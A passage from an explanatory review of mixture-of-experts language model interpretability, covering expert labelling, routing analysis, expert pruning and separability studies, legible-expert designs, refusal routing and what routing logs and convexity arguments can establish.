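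Choosing the best result probably inflates these scores. An ordinary Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters has 36 layers to choose from, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. The experts' scores are also noisier. An average Qwen3 expert would receive about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves 78 for the test, while an ordinary layer has 1,250 test tokens. With only 78, chance alone can move a score by several points, and the highest of thousands of such scores is likely to be inflated by chance. Filtering by route can also change the balance between examples and other tokens, and the paper mentions no step that restores it. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" scores 0.97.

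*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) later found the same gap at k = 1 with 20 concepts about users' preferences. It followed the same procedure and chose the best expert by its accuracy on the test tokens, so it has the same weakness. A cleaner test would choose the expert on one set of tokens and score it on another. It would also divide the ordinary model's neurons into as many blocks as the mixture-of-experts model has experts, so that both models have the same number of candidates to choose from.

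The number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation, because Mixtral has about 3.7 million neurons in its experts, not far below the 4.7 million in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but scores noticeably lower. However, Mixtral has only 256 experts in total, each with a larger sample of tokens, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of sparser routing from the effect of having more experts to choose from.

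Much smaller networks provide evidence that does not depend on selecting the best examples. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained networks to compress 100 numbers, each representing one feature and often equal to zero, and then reconstruct them. One network compressed the input to 20 dimensions. The others divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The researchers measured how many features each network represented per dimension, where a value above 1 means superposition. Superposition was highest in the undivided network and fell as the number of experts rose, because a feature interferes only with other features in the same expert.

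The network divided into experts had a cleaner representation but reconstructed its input less accurately than the undivided network. In another experiment with 1,000 experts and ordinary random starting weights, 461 experts represented no feature free of superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues note that their networks have no attention and work on artificial data, and that the results may not transfer to large models.

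This and the probing results make it plausible that routing reduces the mixing of concepts, although the size of the effect in large models remains uncertain. But finding one good neuron for each of 58 chosen concepts reveals little about the millions of other neurons, and the good neurons may also respond to concepts that nobody tested. Herbst and colleagues do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

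### Labels from the strongest activations

After studying neurons, the same team had a language model write a one-sentence label for each whole expert. They first needed passages on which the expert contributed substantially to the hidden state. The router's weight alone is a poor measure of this, because a chosen expert may still output a vector close to zero. They therefore measured the contribution as g<sub>i</sub>‖E<sub>i</sub>(h)‖, the router weight times the length of the expert's output vector.

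The researchers cut 2 million tokens of text into 32-token passages and kept the 40 with the largest contributions for each expert. The labelling model received 20 of these, along with the three words the expert promoted most at its peaks. The researchers found these words by converting the expert's output directly into vocabulary scores, as if it were the final hidden state. A scoring model then received 10 of the remaining passages, mixed with 10 on which other experts in the layer were active, and judged which fitted the label.

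Most labels scored above 0.8, and many in Qwen3-30B-A3B scored above 0.9. The labels are specific. One expert in OLMoE completes role-playing game terms, another promotes patent vocabulary, and an expert in Qwen3 handles Iran's administrative geography.

An F1 of 0.8 is easier to reach than it sounds. In this set-up, where half the passages are positive, answering "yes" every time scores 0.67. A label can also reach 0.8 while leaving out a large part of what it is meant to describe. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on images of two dogs, one cat and three other animals. The label "dog" has perfect precision because the neuron responds to both dogs, and a recall of two thirds because the label leaves out the cat, which gives an F1 of exactly 0.8.

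High scores also depend on where the passages come from. The labelling model and the scoring model both worked with passages from the expert's top 40, out of the many thousands on which it ran. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises this kind of evaluation of single neurons because it does not test whether a description fits the weaker activations. A high score can mislead even about the strongest activations. One expert in layer 9 of OLMoE was labelled "names and places from Asian and African cultures", and the label scored 0.88. When Herbst and colleagues looked more closely, they concluded that the expert responds to letter sequences such as "iy" and "awa", which are common in those names. One of the expert's examples was the name of a financial website, GuruFocus.

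To test whether labelled experts influence the output, the team picked 30 experts at random from three layers of OLMoE. For each expert, a language model wrote 20 short texts from the label alone, and the team checked them. Each text had a trigger word, where the expert should become active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". In most cases, the labelled expert was the layer's largest contributor to the target word or among the top eight. On texts written for other experts, the router did not choose the labelled expert in 80% of cases.

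Both figures are weaker evidence than they look. OLMoE's router chooses 8 of 64 experts, so an average expert is absent from 87.5% of tokens anyway. And since only eight experts run on a token, any expert that runs and raises the target word's score is automatically in the top eight. Better evidence comes from the contrast with the texts written for the labelled experts, on which those experts ran consistently. The labels therefore have some predictive value for the cases they describe. But because the test starts from the label, it cannot show how much of the expert's work falls outside that label.

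### Descriptions tested on all of an expert's uses

Lasy and colleagues tested descriptions on everything the router sends to an expert. They trained or obtained sparse autoencoders for the hidden states, which gave them tens of thousands of candidate features per layer. They then estimated which features help an expert get chosen, using the expert's margin. This is its score minus the score it has to beat, the k-th highest among the other experts. In the earlier four-expert example, experts 2 and 3 compete for the last place with scores of 1.0 and 0.99, so their margins are 0.01 and −0.01. The researchers calculated how much each feature adds to the margin on each token, and favoured features that help mainly when the expert is chosen.

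A language model received two sets of passages for each of an expert's top 45 features. The feature was active in both sets, but the router chose the expert only in the first. The model then wrote a single description of the expert that covered all the patterns. For expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description includes bruises and other injuries, code and mathematical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

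The team scored the descriptions on 100 passages per expert. The expert was active in 15 of them, close to the fraction of tokens an average expert receives. They also scored labels made with the method of Herbst and colleagues, and a simple rule that predicts the expert from the 100 tokens most often sent to it.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
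| List of frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels from strongest activations, as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Descriptions from many features, by Lasy and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.60 |

One method's labels mostly scored above 0.8 on peak activations but scored 0.31 on the full range of uses in OLMoE, lower than the score for a list of frequent tokens. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

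The drop has several causes. The new test has fewer positive passages, which lowers F1 even for an equally good label, and its scoring instructions are stricter. It also measures how well a label predicts when the router chooses an expert, while the labels describe when the expert contributes most. A label might be right about the important cases but miss many tokens on which the expert runs and changes little. How serious these misses are depends on how much of the expert's total effect its label covers, which nobody has yet measured.

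Even the better descriptions leave a lot out. In gpt-oss-20b, their average precision was 0.47 and their average recall 0.64. Out of 100 passages, such a description would pick out roughly 10 of the 15 on which the expert was active and wrongly accept about 11 others. Longer descriptions help, but with diminishing returns. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens but raised the score by only 0.03.

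Part of the loss comes from putting the routing into words. A classifier that used the feature activations directly predicted routing in layer 12 with an average F1 of 0.73, although it was tested on individual tokens, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Its score fell to 0.19 when it could use only one feature per token. Routing evidently depends on many features at once, which makes it hard to describe in a sentence.

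### One task, many subjects

To measure how varied an expert's inputs are, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predict its use and had a language model describe each one. They sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The 20 features would all fall into one cluster if the expert handled a single coherent subject, and into about 50 × (1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>) ≈ 16.6 clusters if they were selected at random. The averages were 11.3 for a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for the last layer of OLMoE.

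These numbers fall between those expected for a single narrow subject and for a random mixture, but both reference points are rough. The figure for chance, 16.6, assumes clusters of equal size. Unequal clusters would lower it, so the experts may be closer to random than they appear. A broad subject such as medicine could easily spread over several of the 50 clusters, so a coherent expert could score above 1.

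An average of 11 clusters is also compatible with each expert having a single task. The clusters group an expert's inputs by meaning, not by what the expert does with them. An expert that closes brackets could process text from papers on physics, biology and economics, so its predictive features could fall into many clusters. Lasy and colleagues leave this possibility open, suggesting that routers may group inputs that need similar processing. The number of clusters cannot show whether they do.

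Herbst and colleagues measured experts' inputs and outputs separately. They divided the vocabulary into clusters of similar words and calculated how far an expert's mix of clusters differs from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). With 5,000 clusters, the bracket-closing expert in OLMoE's last layer scored 0.065 for the tokens it receives and 0.349 for the words it promotes. One would expect a task specialist to show this combination of near-ordinary input and distinctive output.

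The same measurements are weaker evidence for the more general claim that these experts handle fine-grained tasks rather than broad subjects. Herbst and colleagues consider this claim strongly supported because output scores in late layers rise steeply from 10 clusters to 5,000. But this kind of measure can only go up when finer categories subdivide coarser ones, so some of the rise would appear for any expert whose output differs at all from the average.

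An expert can also have a mixed function even when its individual neurons have clear ones. Probing shows that particular neurons respond to particular concepts, and a single expert may contain hundreds of such neurons. One could respond to injuries and another to diodes, with the router sending both kinds of token to that expert. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) offers some support for this picture. It examines about a million features per layer and finds that, in every layer, more than half have a single dominant expert. Since there are far more features than experts, many experts must each dominate a large number of features. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) responds to the dispute by studying how neurons specialise within and across experts.

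The findings about tasks and about mixtures are therefore compatible. An expert's largest contributions may come from one recognisable task, while the router also sends it many other tokens for other reasons. Some experts, like the bracket closer, may do only one thing, but others, like the expert for bruises and diodes, apparently do several, and a short label for them is accurate only if it lists those functions.

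### Why the route itself is hard to interpret

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain routing by the hidden states of tokens. Tokens with similar hidden states get similar router scores, so texts on different subjects are routed differently because their hidden states differ. But in five models, tokens with very different hidden states sometimes had similar scores too. Two tokens may therefore share an expert without having anything else in common, and explaining why they share it requires first understanding the hidden states, which remains an open problem.

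Wang and colleagues then checked whether expert use follows the content of a text. They took 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems and recorded which experts in three mixture-of-experts models handled most of the tokens. Solutions to the same problem written by different models shared about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems written by the same model. The style of the model that wrote a solution seems to affect expert use at least as much as the mathematics in it.

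The experts a model uses while reading a question also do not predict which ones it will use while answering. Ling-mini used almost the same experts for both questions in a related pair while it processed the prompts. Once it began to write, the similarity held for some pairs and dropped sharply for others. In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts for a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon until the answer to the exam question began. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fixed format with which gpt-oss-20b starts its answers causes this similarity, because the similarity decreased when they removed the formatting around the prompt.

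In a pruning experiment on the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, researchers kept only the 12 experts used most on a single handwritten paragraph and removed the other 20. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts alone, but it rose substantially when the text included answers. Someone who tested only prompts could have concluded that most experts in those layers hardly matter. The labels based on experts' strongest activations have a similar gap, because they come from existing documents rather than text the model was generating.

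### Reading the path instead of the expert

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey accept that individual experts are polysemantic and look for meaning in expert paths. They begin with an exact property of the router. Because its scores are s = Wh, it responds only to the part of h that lies in the space spanned by the rows of W. Any hidden state therefore splits into two perpendicular parts:

h = h<sub>vis</sub> + h<sub>blind</sub>, with Wh<sub>blind</sub> = 0

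Suppose the hidden state h has three entries and the router has two experts, with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). For h = (2, 1, 5), the router-visible part is (2, 1, 0) and the router-blind part is (0, 0, 5). Changing the 5 leaves the router's scores at 2 and 1. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden state has 2,880 entries and each layer has 32 experts, so at most 32 dimensions are visible to a layer's router and at least 2,848 are not.

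Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on the visible and blind parts in six models. The visible part predicted the top expert in the same layer about 99% of the time, as expected, but the top expert in the next layer only about 35% of the time. The blind part predicted the next layer's top expert about 65–75% of the time. Each layer evidently turns information that its own router could not use into information that the next router can use. The language of the text and the token's identity and position were mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers, which may explain why earlier researchers found only weak links between these properties and routing.

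If each layer sorts tokens by a different property, nine layers together sort them finely. Ye and colleagues recorded the highest-scoring expert in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, and grouped tokens that had the same sequence of experts, or path. One group contained English and Chinese words for exhibitions, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon followed visibly different paths in programming code, before a list and in a time of day.

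The groups are impressive, but the method makes some coherence almost inevitable. With 32 experts and nine layers there are 32<sup>9</sup>, or about 35 trillion, possible paths, far more than the number of tokens, so tokens that match on all nine choices are likely to have very similar hidden states. A comparison by Ye and colleagues supports this reading. They grouped tokens by clusters in the visible part, the blind part and the whole hidden state, again over nine layers, and at least 95% of the groups were interpretable in every case. The visible part's groups were more varied. Ten tokens from one of them included 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole. So the visible part does seem to group words by role rather than spelling, but it is not the only part that produces interpretable groups.

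Paths would also make poor units for verification. There are too many to specify one at a time, and the recorded path leaves out three of the four experts that run in each layer. A path is also easier to disturb than a single choice, because a change in any of the nine layers produces a different path. Most importantly, a path depends only on the visible parts of the hidden states, while the experts process the whole states. Two tokens with the same visible part get the same experts with the same weights but can differ in thousands of other dimensions that affect what those experts output, so even a complete account of when an expert runs would not establish what it does.

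### From a label to a specification

The bracket-closing expert is about the best case available. Its label, which describes it as closing LaTeX expressions by predicting braces and formatting marks, scored a perfect 1.0, but that score comes from 20 passages. The label also leaves most of the expert's behaviour open, whereas the eight-line specification of the Java sorting routine determines which outputs are acceptable for every array. The label does not specify which brace to promote, how strongly, or what to do with the variables and punctuation that the router also sends to the expert.

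A label also cannot reveal a fault, because it only summarizes what an expert already does. Another expert in the same layer got a label about verbs of achievement and overcoming, which scored 0.18 because the expert also promoted ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". Herbst and colleagues reasonably concluded that the label was too narrow, but if the label had been a specification, the same mismatch would count against the expert. Someone would have to write that specification separately, by deciding what each expert ought to do.

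It might still be possible to write part of a specification. It could require that whenever a LaTeX expression is open and the router chooses this expert, the expert's output raises the score of a closing brace more than that of any other token. Researchers could test this requirement on millions of tokens, and a failure would be informative. Proving it is harder because the condition is about text, while the expert receives a list of 2,048 numbers. Researchers would first have to define exactly which lists mean that an expression is open.

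For now, labels are most useful for suggesting where to look and what to test. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating them as tentative, checking them by removing experts and trying unusual inputs, and not relying on interpretability alone as a safety guarantee. Even the requirement about braces would cover only what one expert adds to the hidden state. The other seven experts that run on the same token, and every later layer, also affect whether the model writes the brace.

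## Whether an expert can be separated from the rest of the model

In one narrow sense, every expert is already separate, because its output depends only on its own weights and the hidden state it receives. Apart from rounding, the same hidden state produces the same output whether the expert runs alone or in the model. But the rest of the model determines which hidden states the expert receives and how its output affects the answer. The second premise of the argument from modularity therefore also requires that findings about an expert alone remain true and useful once it is back in the model.

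Researchers have tested this by deleting experts, running a few without the rest, and substituting one for another. Each test concerns a different property:

- An expert is removable if deleting it harms only the function it serves.
- It is self-sufficient if it still performs that function when most other experts are gone.
- It is replaceable if an equivalent part can take over without changing what the model does.

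A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, an expert may be removable only because the model contains an exact duplicate of it.

### Deleting experts from ordinary models

Developers delete experts to save memory, and ordinary models often perform nearly as well without them. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2, by deleting the half of their experts whose weighted output was smallest on average. Accuracy on code generation fell by no more than 2%. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (Martin, Bandarkar and Peng, 2026) kept the experts that gpt-oss-20b used most for translation. With half the experts gone and no retraining, the translation score fell only from 0.942 to 0.930. With 69% gone it was 0.859, and beyond that the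 model increasingly produced malformed text or reasoned in endless loops.

These results could mean that the deleted experts had separate functions that the tests did not need, or that the experts duplicated one another. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) found a lot of redundancy in OLMoE. The study switched off increasing numbers of the eight experts chosen for a token, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers tested, switching off seven of the eight lowered the probability of the correct next token by no more than about 8% on average. In the last layer, the loss was about 14% with two experts off and 35% with seven. If nearly any expert can be removed with little effect, being able to remove a particular one is poor evidence that it has a separate function.

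Whether a deletion looks harmless also depends on the test. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) tested deletions on five tasks from the web-hosting company Hostinger. Deleting a quarter of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B barely changed its scores for classifying products and writing email templates, but the share of acceptable descriptions of web domains fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Deleting half the experts lowered the email score from 70 to 45 out of 100, mostly because answers broke format rules, for example with invalid code or text that never stopped. In languages other than English, most of the failed domain descriptions copied an English phrase from the prompt.

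None of these studies tested directly whether deleting a group of experts harms one ability and spares the rest. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, did so with Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere. For each of six kinds of text, they identified the 16 experts that the router favoured most strongly and wrote down their predictions before switching any off. A group counted as a module if it met two conditions:

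1. Switching it off did more damage to its own kind of text than switching off 16 random experts.
2. The worst side effect on another kind of text was at most a third of the main effect.

Only the Arabic group met both conditions once the researchers allowed for sampling error. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) The Spanish group was almost exactly at the limit because removing it also worsened the model's performance on Arabic. The mathematics group looked selective when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to written solutions. But when the model had to solve problems itself, removing the group lowered its scores by 16 points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, although these tests had only 25 and 80 questions.

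Removing even the Arabic group did harm elsewhere. The loss on English text rose by 0.43, increasing perplexity by about half, though removing any 16 experts might have caused part of that. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates well because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, while mathematics, code and general reasoning share parts of the model. They draw no conclusion about how common modules are in other models.

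### EMO: training groups of experts to work alone

An ordinary training objective does not reward separability. Wang, Bhagia and Min changed the objective in their model EMO, using the fact that tokens in one document usually share a subject. During training, the router handles each document as follows:

1. It computes its usual probabilities for every token and averages them over the document.
2. It keeps the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool.
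3. Every token chooses its experts from that pool, and a shared expert runs as well.

The pool size d varies randomly by document, from 8 to all 127 routed experts. When the researchers used a fixed size, the model later worked well only with groups of that size. Nobody labels the documents by subject, so any division into subjects emerges from training.

Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO, a model with 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, on 1 trillion tokens. They also trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data. For each subject in two collections of exam questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, they ranked the experts by average routing probability on a few examples, kept the highest-ranked and deleted the rest. When they kept 25% of the experts, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point for EMO and about 10 for the standard model. When they kept 12.5%, the drops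 were about 3 and 15 points. On MMLU, a 15-point drop would leave the standard model close to the 25% that guessing achieves.

As a control, the researchers kept randomly chosen experts instead, and EMO's scores quickly fell to the level of guessing. The selected groups therefore did well because of which experts they contained, not just because of redundancy.

Separability cost the full model a little on most tests:

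| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The standard model's steep losses are consistent with the successful deletions described above. Those deletions removed about half the experts, often from much larger models, while this test removed at least three quarters from a small one.

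EMO is good evidence that groups of experts can be self-sufficient. The groups had 16 or 32 experts in every layer and still relied on the model's attention components, so the result does not extend to single experts. It also does not show whether deleting a group would remove its subject from the model. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest such removal as a future use, for example to exclude experts associated with gambling from applications for children.

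One preliminary test bears on the second premise. The researchers took out a group of 32 experts, trained it further on its own, and put it back in place of the original 32. The full model improved, but it did not match the group running alone. The retrained experts had the same weights in both settings, so something else must explain the difference, probably that tokens could again go to the other experts. A group's test score when run alone may therefore not hold once the group is back in the model.

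### FlexOlmo: training experts on separate data

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) separates experts by their training data. The method is designed for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their documents. Each contributor starts from the same public model with 7 billion parameters, adds a new expert beside the public one in every layer, and trains only the new expert and its row of the router's table. To combine the contributions, the developers put the experts side by side and stack the rows. The full version has 37 billion parameters, with one public expert and seven others trained on material such as news, computer code and academic papers.

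If a contributor withdraws, the developers can remove the influence of its data by deleting the expert trained on it, because no other expert processed that data. Ordinary training cannot guarantee this. The guarantee follows from how the model was built, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. It is less strict if the developers take the optional last step of tuning the whole router on public documents that a classifier picked for their resemblance to the private ones.

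But the guarantee about data does not extend to behaviour. Deleting the news expert made the model worse at writing news and changed little elsewhere. Yet the public model, whose developers had filtered news articles out of its training data, still scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full version. Deleting an expert to prevent a behaviour may therefore fail, because the rest of the model can still produce it.

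The experts also work well together only because each was trained alongside the same frozen component. In a smaller version with four experts, the average score on 24 tasks was 46.7 with this training and 38.8 without it, not much better than the public model's 36.9. Tuning the router raised the 46.7 to 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

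### Putting one expert in place of another

A part can always replace an expert if it gives exactly the same output for every input. In practice, substitutes are approximate, and even small differences in output may change which expert a later router chooses when the scores are nearly tied.

The best-studied substitution merges two experts into one. Lasby and colleagues explain why this is difficult. When the router chooses experts i and j, their joint contribution is

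g<sub>i</sub>E<sub>i</sub>(h) + g<sub>j</sub>E<sub>j</sub>(h) = (g<sub>i</sub> + g<sub>j</sub>) × [rE<sub>i</sub>(h) + (1 − r)E<sub>j</sub>(h)], where r = g<sub>i</sub> / (g<sub>i</sub> + g<sub>j</sub>)

The share r changes from token to token, but a merged expert must use one fixed blend. In the earlier example, experts 1 and 2 had outputs of 1 and 4 and weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which gave 1.81. If another token produced the same outputs with the weights reversed, the result would be 3.19. An equal blend gives 2.5 for both tokens. The error disappears only if the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion or the experts are identical.

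Rasymas and Kvedaras compared deletion with REAM, a recent merging method that keeps almost the same experts as deletion does but blends the others into them. REAM does not add the two weights together, so the argument above does not fully apply to it, but it still did significantly worse than deletion in 16 of 20 comparisons and better in only two. On the writing tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 93.6% of its quality after deleting a quarter of its experts and 62.5% after merging. On academic benchmarks, the two methods scored within a point of each other. A substitute that looks equivalent on standard tests may therefore fail at the work the model is used for.

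### Experts designed to be legible

Other designers make experts so small that each might have a single clear function. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built models with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many complete sub-networks would take too much memory, so Monet assembles each expert from two halves. It stores 512 versions of each half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. The experts are therefore not fully separate. Each shares one half with 511 others and the other half with another 511, so changing one expert's weights would affect 1,022 more.

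Park and colleagues trained models with 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The better of two versions scored slightly below ordinary models of similar size, for example 47.8% against 48.4% on average over eight benchmarks. The team then tried to remove knowledge of one subject at a time by deleting all the experts assigned to it. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router was at least twice as likely to use it for that subject as for any other.

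Removing the experts tied to one subject lowered accuracy in that subject by 0.4 to 5.5 points across 14 subjects, and usually changed accuracy in the others less. Models of this size score about 35% on MMLU, some 10 points above guessing, so the average fall of about 2.7 points leaves most of that margin. Removing experts worked better for programming languages. In a version trained on code, success in the target language fell by 9 to 31 points and in the others by about 1 or 2 on average.

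Park and colleagues also deleted experts whose use correlated with toxic text. On prompts that tend to elicit such text, deleting 4.1% of the experts lowered the measured probability of a toxic continuation from 93% to 77%, with no loss on general benchmarks. Deleting 14.4% lowered it to 56%, with a small loss in general performance. The deleted experts clearly contribute to toxic output, but so does much of the rest of the model. The researchers describe their criteria for choosing experts as basic, so better selection might reduce toxicity further.

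The simplest possible expert has just one neuron. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, used such "rank-1" experts, which compute

E<sub>i</sub>(h) = φ(a<sub>i</sub> · h) b<sub>i</sub>

The expert compares the hidden state with one learned list of numbers, a<sub>i</sub>, applies a non-linear function φ to the result, and uses the output to scale a second learned list, b<sub>i</sub>. It can therefore add only larger or smaller amounts of the same update. Every expert has a position in a 64-dimensional space. The router computes a position for the token in that space and runs the four experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

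To see what an expert promotes, the researchers converted b<sub>i</sub> into vocabulary scores. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes European capitals. They then intervened in several ways:

- Moving tokens towards the position of an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts.
- Blocking one expert lowered the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking another lowered that of place words by 23%. Blocking random experts had no effect.
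- Replacing the output list of the place-word expert cut the probability of place words by 46% and left unrelated prompts unchanged.

Blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. The labels of the other experts had predictive value, and a person can inspect each of these experts completely. But Ternovtsii and Bilak classed only about 15% of the 8,192 experts as clearly monosemantic and 65% as moderately polysemantic. A simple formula evidently does not ensure that an expert has a single meaning, although they call the experts monosemantic by construction.

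The models had only 76 to 84 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia articles, so the results may not carry over to large models. The geometry was also unnecessary for control, since models with ordinary routers responded to similar interventions. It does let researchers identify an expert's speciality from its position, without running test prompts.

In a related design, each expert has an "anchor", a learned list of numbers that the router compares with the token's hidden state. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports a perplexity of 12.57 for this design, slightly worse than the 12.45 for an ordinary router. The anchors did not make the experts more specialised. Specialisation depended mainly on the training method. The similarity scores explain why the router chose an expert, "without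 claiming to explain the expert's internal computation".

### What an expert responds to and what it computes

The LessWrong post *Interpretable by Construction* describes work on small experts inspired by Monet, in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Groups of these experts came to specialise in areas such as code and biomedical text without supervision. The author does not consider this enough, because knowing what tends to activate an expert is different from knowing what it computes. For example, an expert activated by the names of medicines could make the model more likely to give the correct dose or a dangerous one, and the list of tokens that activate it would be the same in either case.

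Using rank-1 experts partly addresses this objection, since anyone can write down exactly what each expert computes. But the formula is written in terms of directions in the hidden state, and someone still has to find out what those directions mean and what later layers do with them.

Experts can also carry meaning jointly. A commenter on the post gives an example with two units, where the model represents a dog when only the first is active, a cat when only the second is active, and a bird when both are. Someone who studied the units separately could describe one as "dog or bird" and the other as "cat or bird", but would miss that the combination has its own meaning. The author's model runs up to 12 experts per layer on a token, so many combinations could have meanings of their own. The author proposes looking for them by checking whether pairs of experts fire together in patterns that their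 separate activity would not predict.

### Whether refusal sits in particular experts

If a few experts were responsible for refusing harmful requests, people could concentrate on verifying those. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, looked for such experts in Mixtral. Siddiky recorded how often the router used each expert on ten benign and ten harmful prompts. By that measure, 216 of Mixtral's 256 experts were not specific to either kind of prompt. The number was 245 by a second measure, based on how sensitive the model's error was to each expert's row of the router table.

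These counts depend on cutoffs that Siddiky chose after inspecting the data, and 20 prompts is a small sample. But the overall distributions were also similar, and Siddiky concludes that safety-related routing in Mixtral is subtle and distributed. Switching off a handful of experts made refusals somewhat less common, but most prompts got the same kind of response as before, and a few were newly refused. The number of refusals before any intervention differed between the two runs by about as much as the interventions changed it. Siddiky also did not test switching off random experts for comparison, so the experiment is weak evidence that these particular experts matter for refusal.

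Mixtral may be an unusual case. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that differences in routing between harmful and harmless prompts were more concentrated in OLMoE and gpt-oss than in Mixtral. It suggests that Mixtral's eight large experts per layer each have to handle more varied work. A difference in routing might still reflect the subject of the request rather than the decision to refuse it. According to *RASET* (2026), a model's response can change to a refusal while its routing barely changes.

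### What a log of experts can establish

A log of which experts ran does not prove how the model behaved, because the router in each layer chooses experts before they compute anything. If someone rewrote the experts in the last layer, the log for any given text would stay the same, even if the model's predictions changed completely. The rewritten place-word expert is a small example of how much such a change can matter.

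The log is also a poor guide to which experts mattered. Engmann and colleagues tested four statistics that developers use to rank experts, including how often the router chooses an expert and how large its output is. For tokens in three models, they switched off the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked of the experts that ran, and compared the damage. None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more damage in any layer they tested. The router's weight for the particular token had some predictive value, but only in OLMoE's last layer, and the effect was small. So a log that includes the weights is slightly more informative than a list of expert numbers.

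Logs may be more useful for raising suspicion. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that a developer should take a closer look if EMO relied heavily on creative-writing experts to answer a mathematics question. This check depends on how EMO was trained. When the researchers grouped tokens by their routes, EMO's groups matched subjects such as health or US politics. The standard model's groups matched categories such as prepositions and definite articles, which appear in texts on any subject, so an auditor could not spot this kind of mismatch.

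## What can be proved about a model with routing

Even if researchers had written a specification for every expert and shown that each expert meets it inside the model, they would still need the third premise of the argument from modularity, that properties of the parts combine into a property of the whole. A short mathematical argument shows which properties combine within a single layer, but extending the result from one layer to the model's answer is much harder.

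### Properties that survive averaging

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Intervals, boxes and balls are convex, but rings and pairs of separate intervals are not. When weights are positive and add up to 1, the weighted average of points in a convex set is also in the set. So if every expert's output always lies in the same convex set, the mixture does too, whichever experts the router chooses.

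In the earlier example, the four experts' outputs were 1, 4, −4 and 0, which all lie between −4 and 4. A tiny change in one score made the layer's output jump from 1.81 to −0.35, but both values are within that range, and so is the output for any other choice of experts. We can therefore prove this bound without analysing the router. Real experts' outputs can be bounded too, because the normalisation step limits the length of the hidden state they receive, and the size of an expert's weights then limits the length of its output.

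The argument needs a correction for layers that skip the renormalisation, such as the one in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026), because their weights add up to less than 1. An upper limit on the size of the output still holds, because smaller weights only shrink the mixture, but a lower limit may fail. If two experts both output 4 and their weights are 0.56 and 0.21, the layer outputs about 3.1, although each expert meets the requirement "at least 4". Shared experts and the old hidden state also add to the result, so a proof has to bound them separately.

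Many important properties are not convex. For example, two controllers may each steer a vehicle safely around an obstacle, one to the left and the other to the right. If a router gives them equal weight, the vehicle goes straight ahead and hits the obstacle, because the safe steering angles form two separate intervals and the average of the two controllers' angles falls between them.

The same thing can happen with words. Suppose two experts add the following amounts to the scores of three words:

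| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Equal mixture | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

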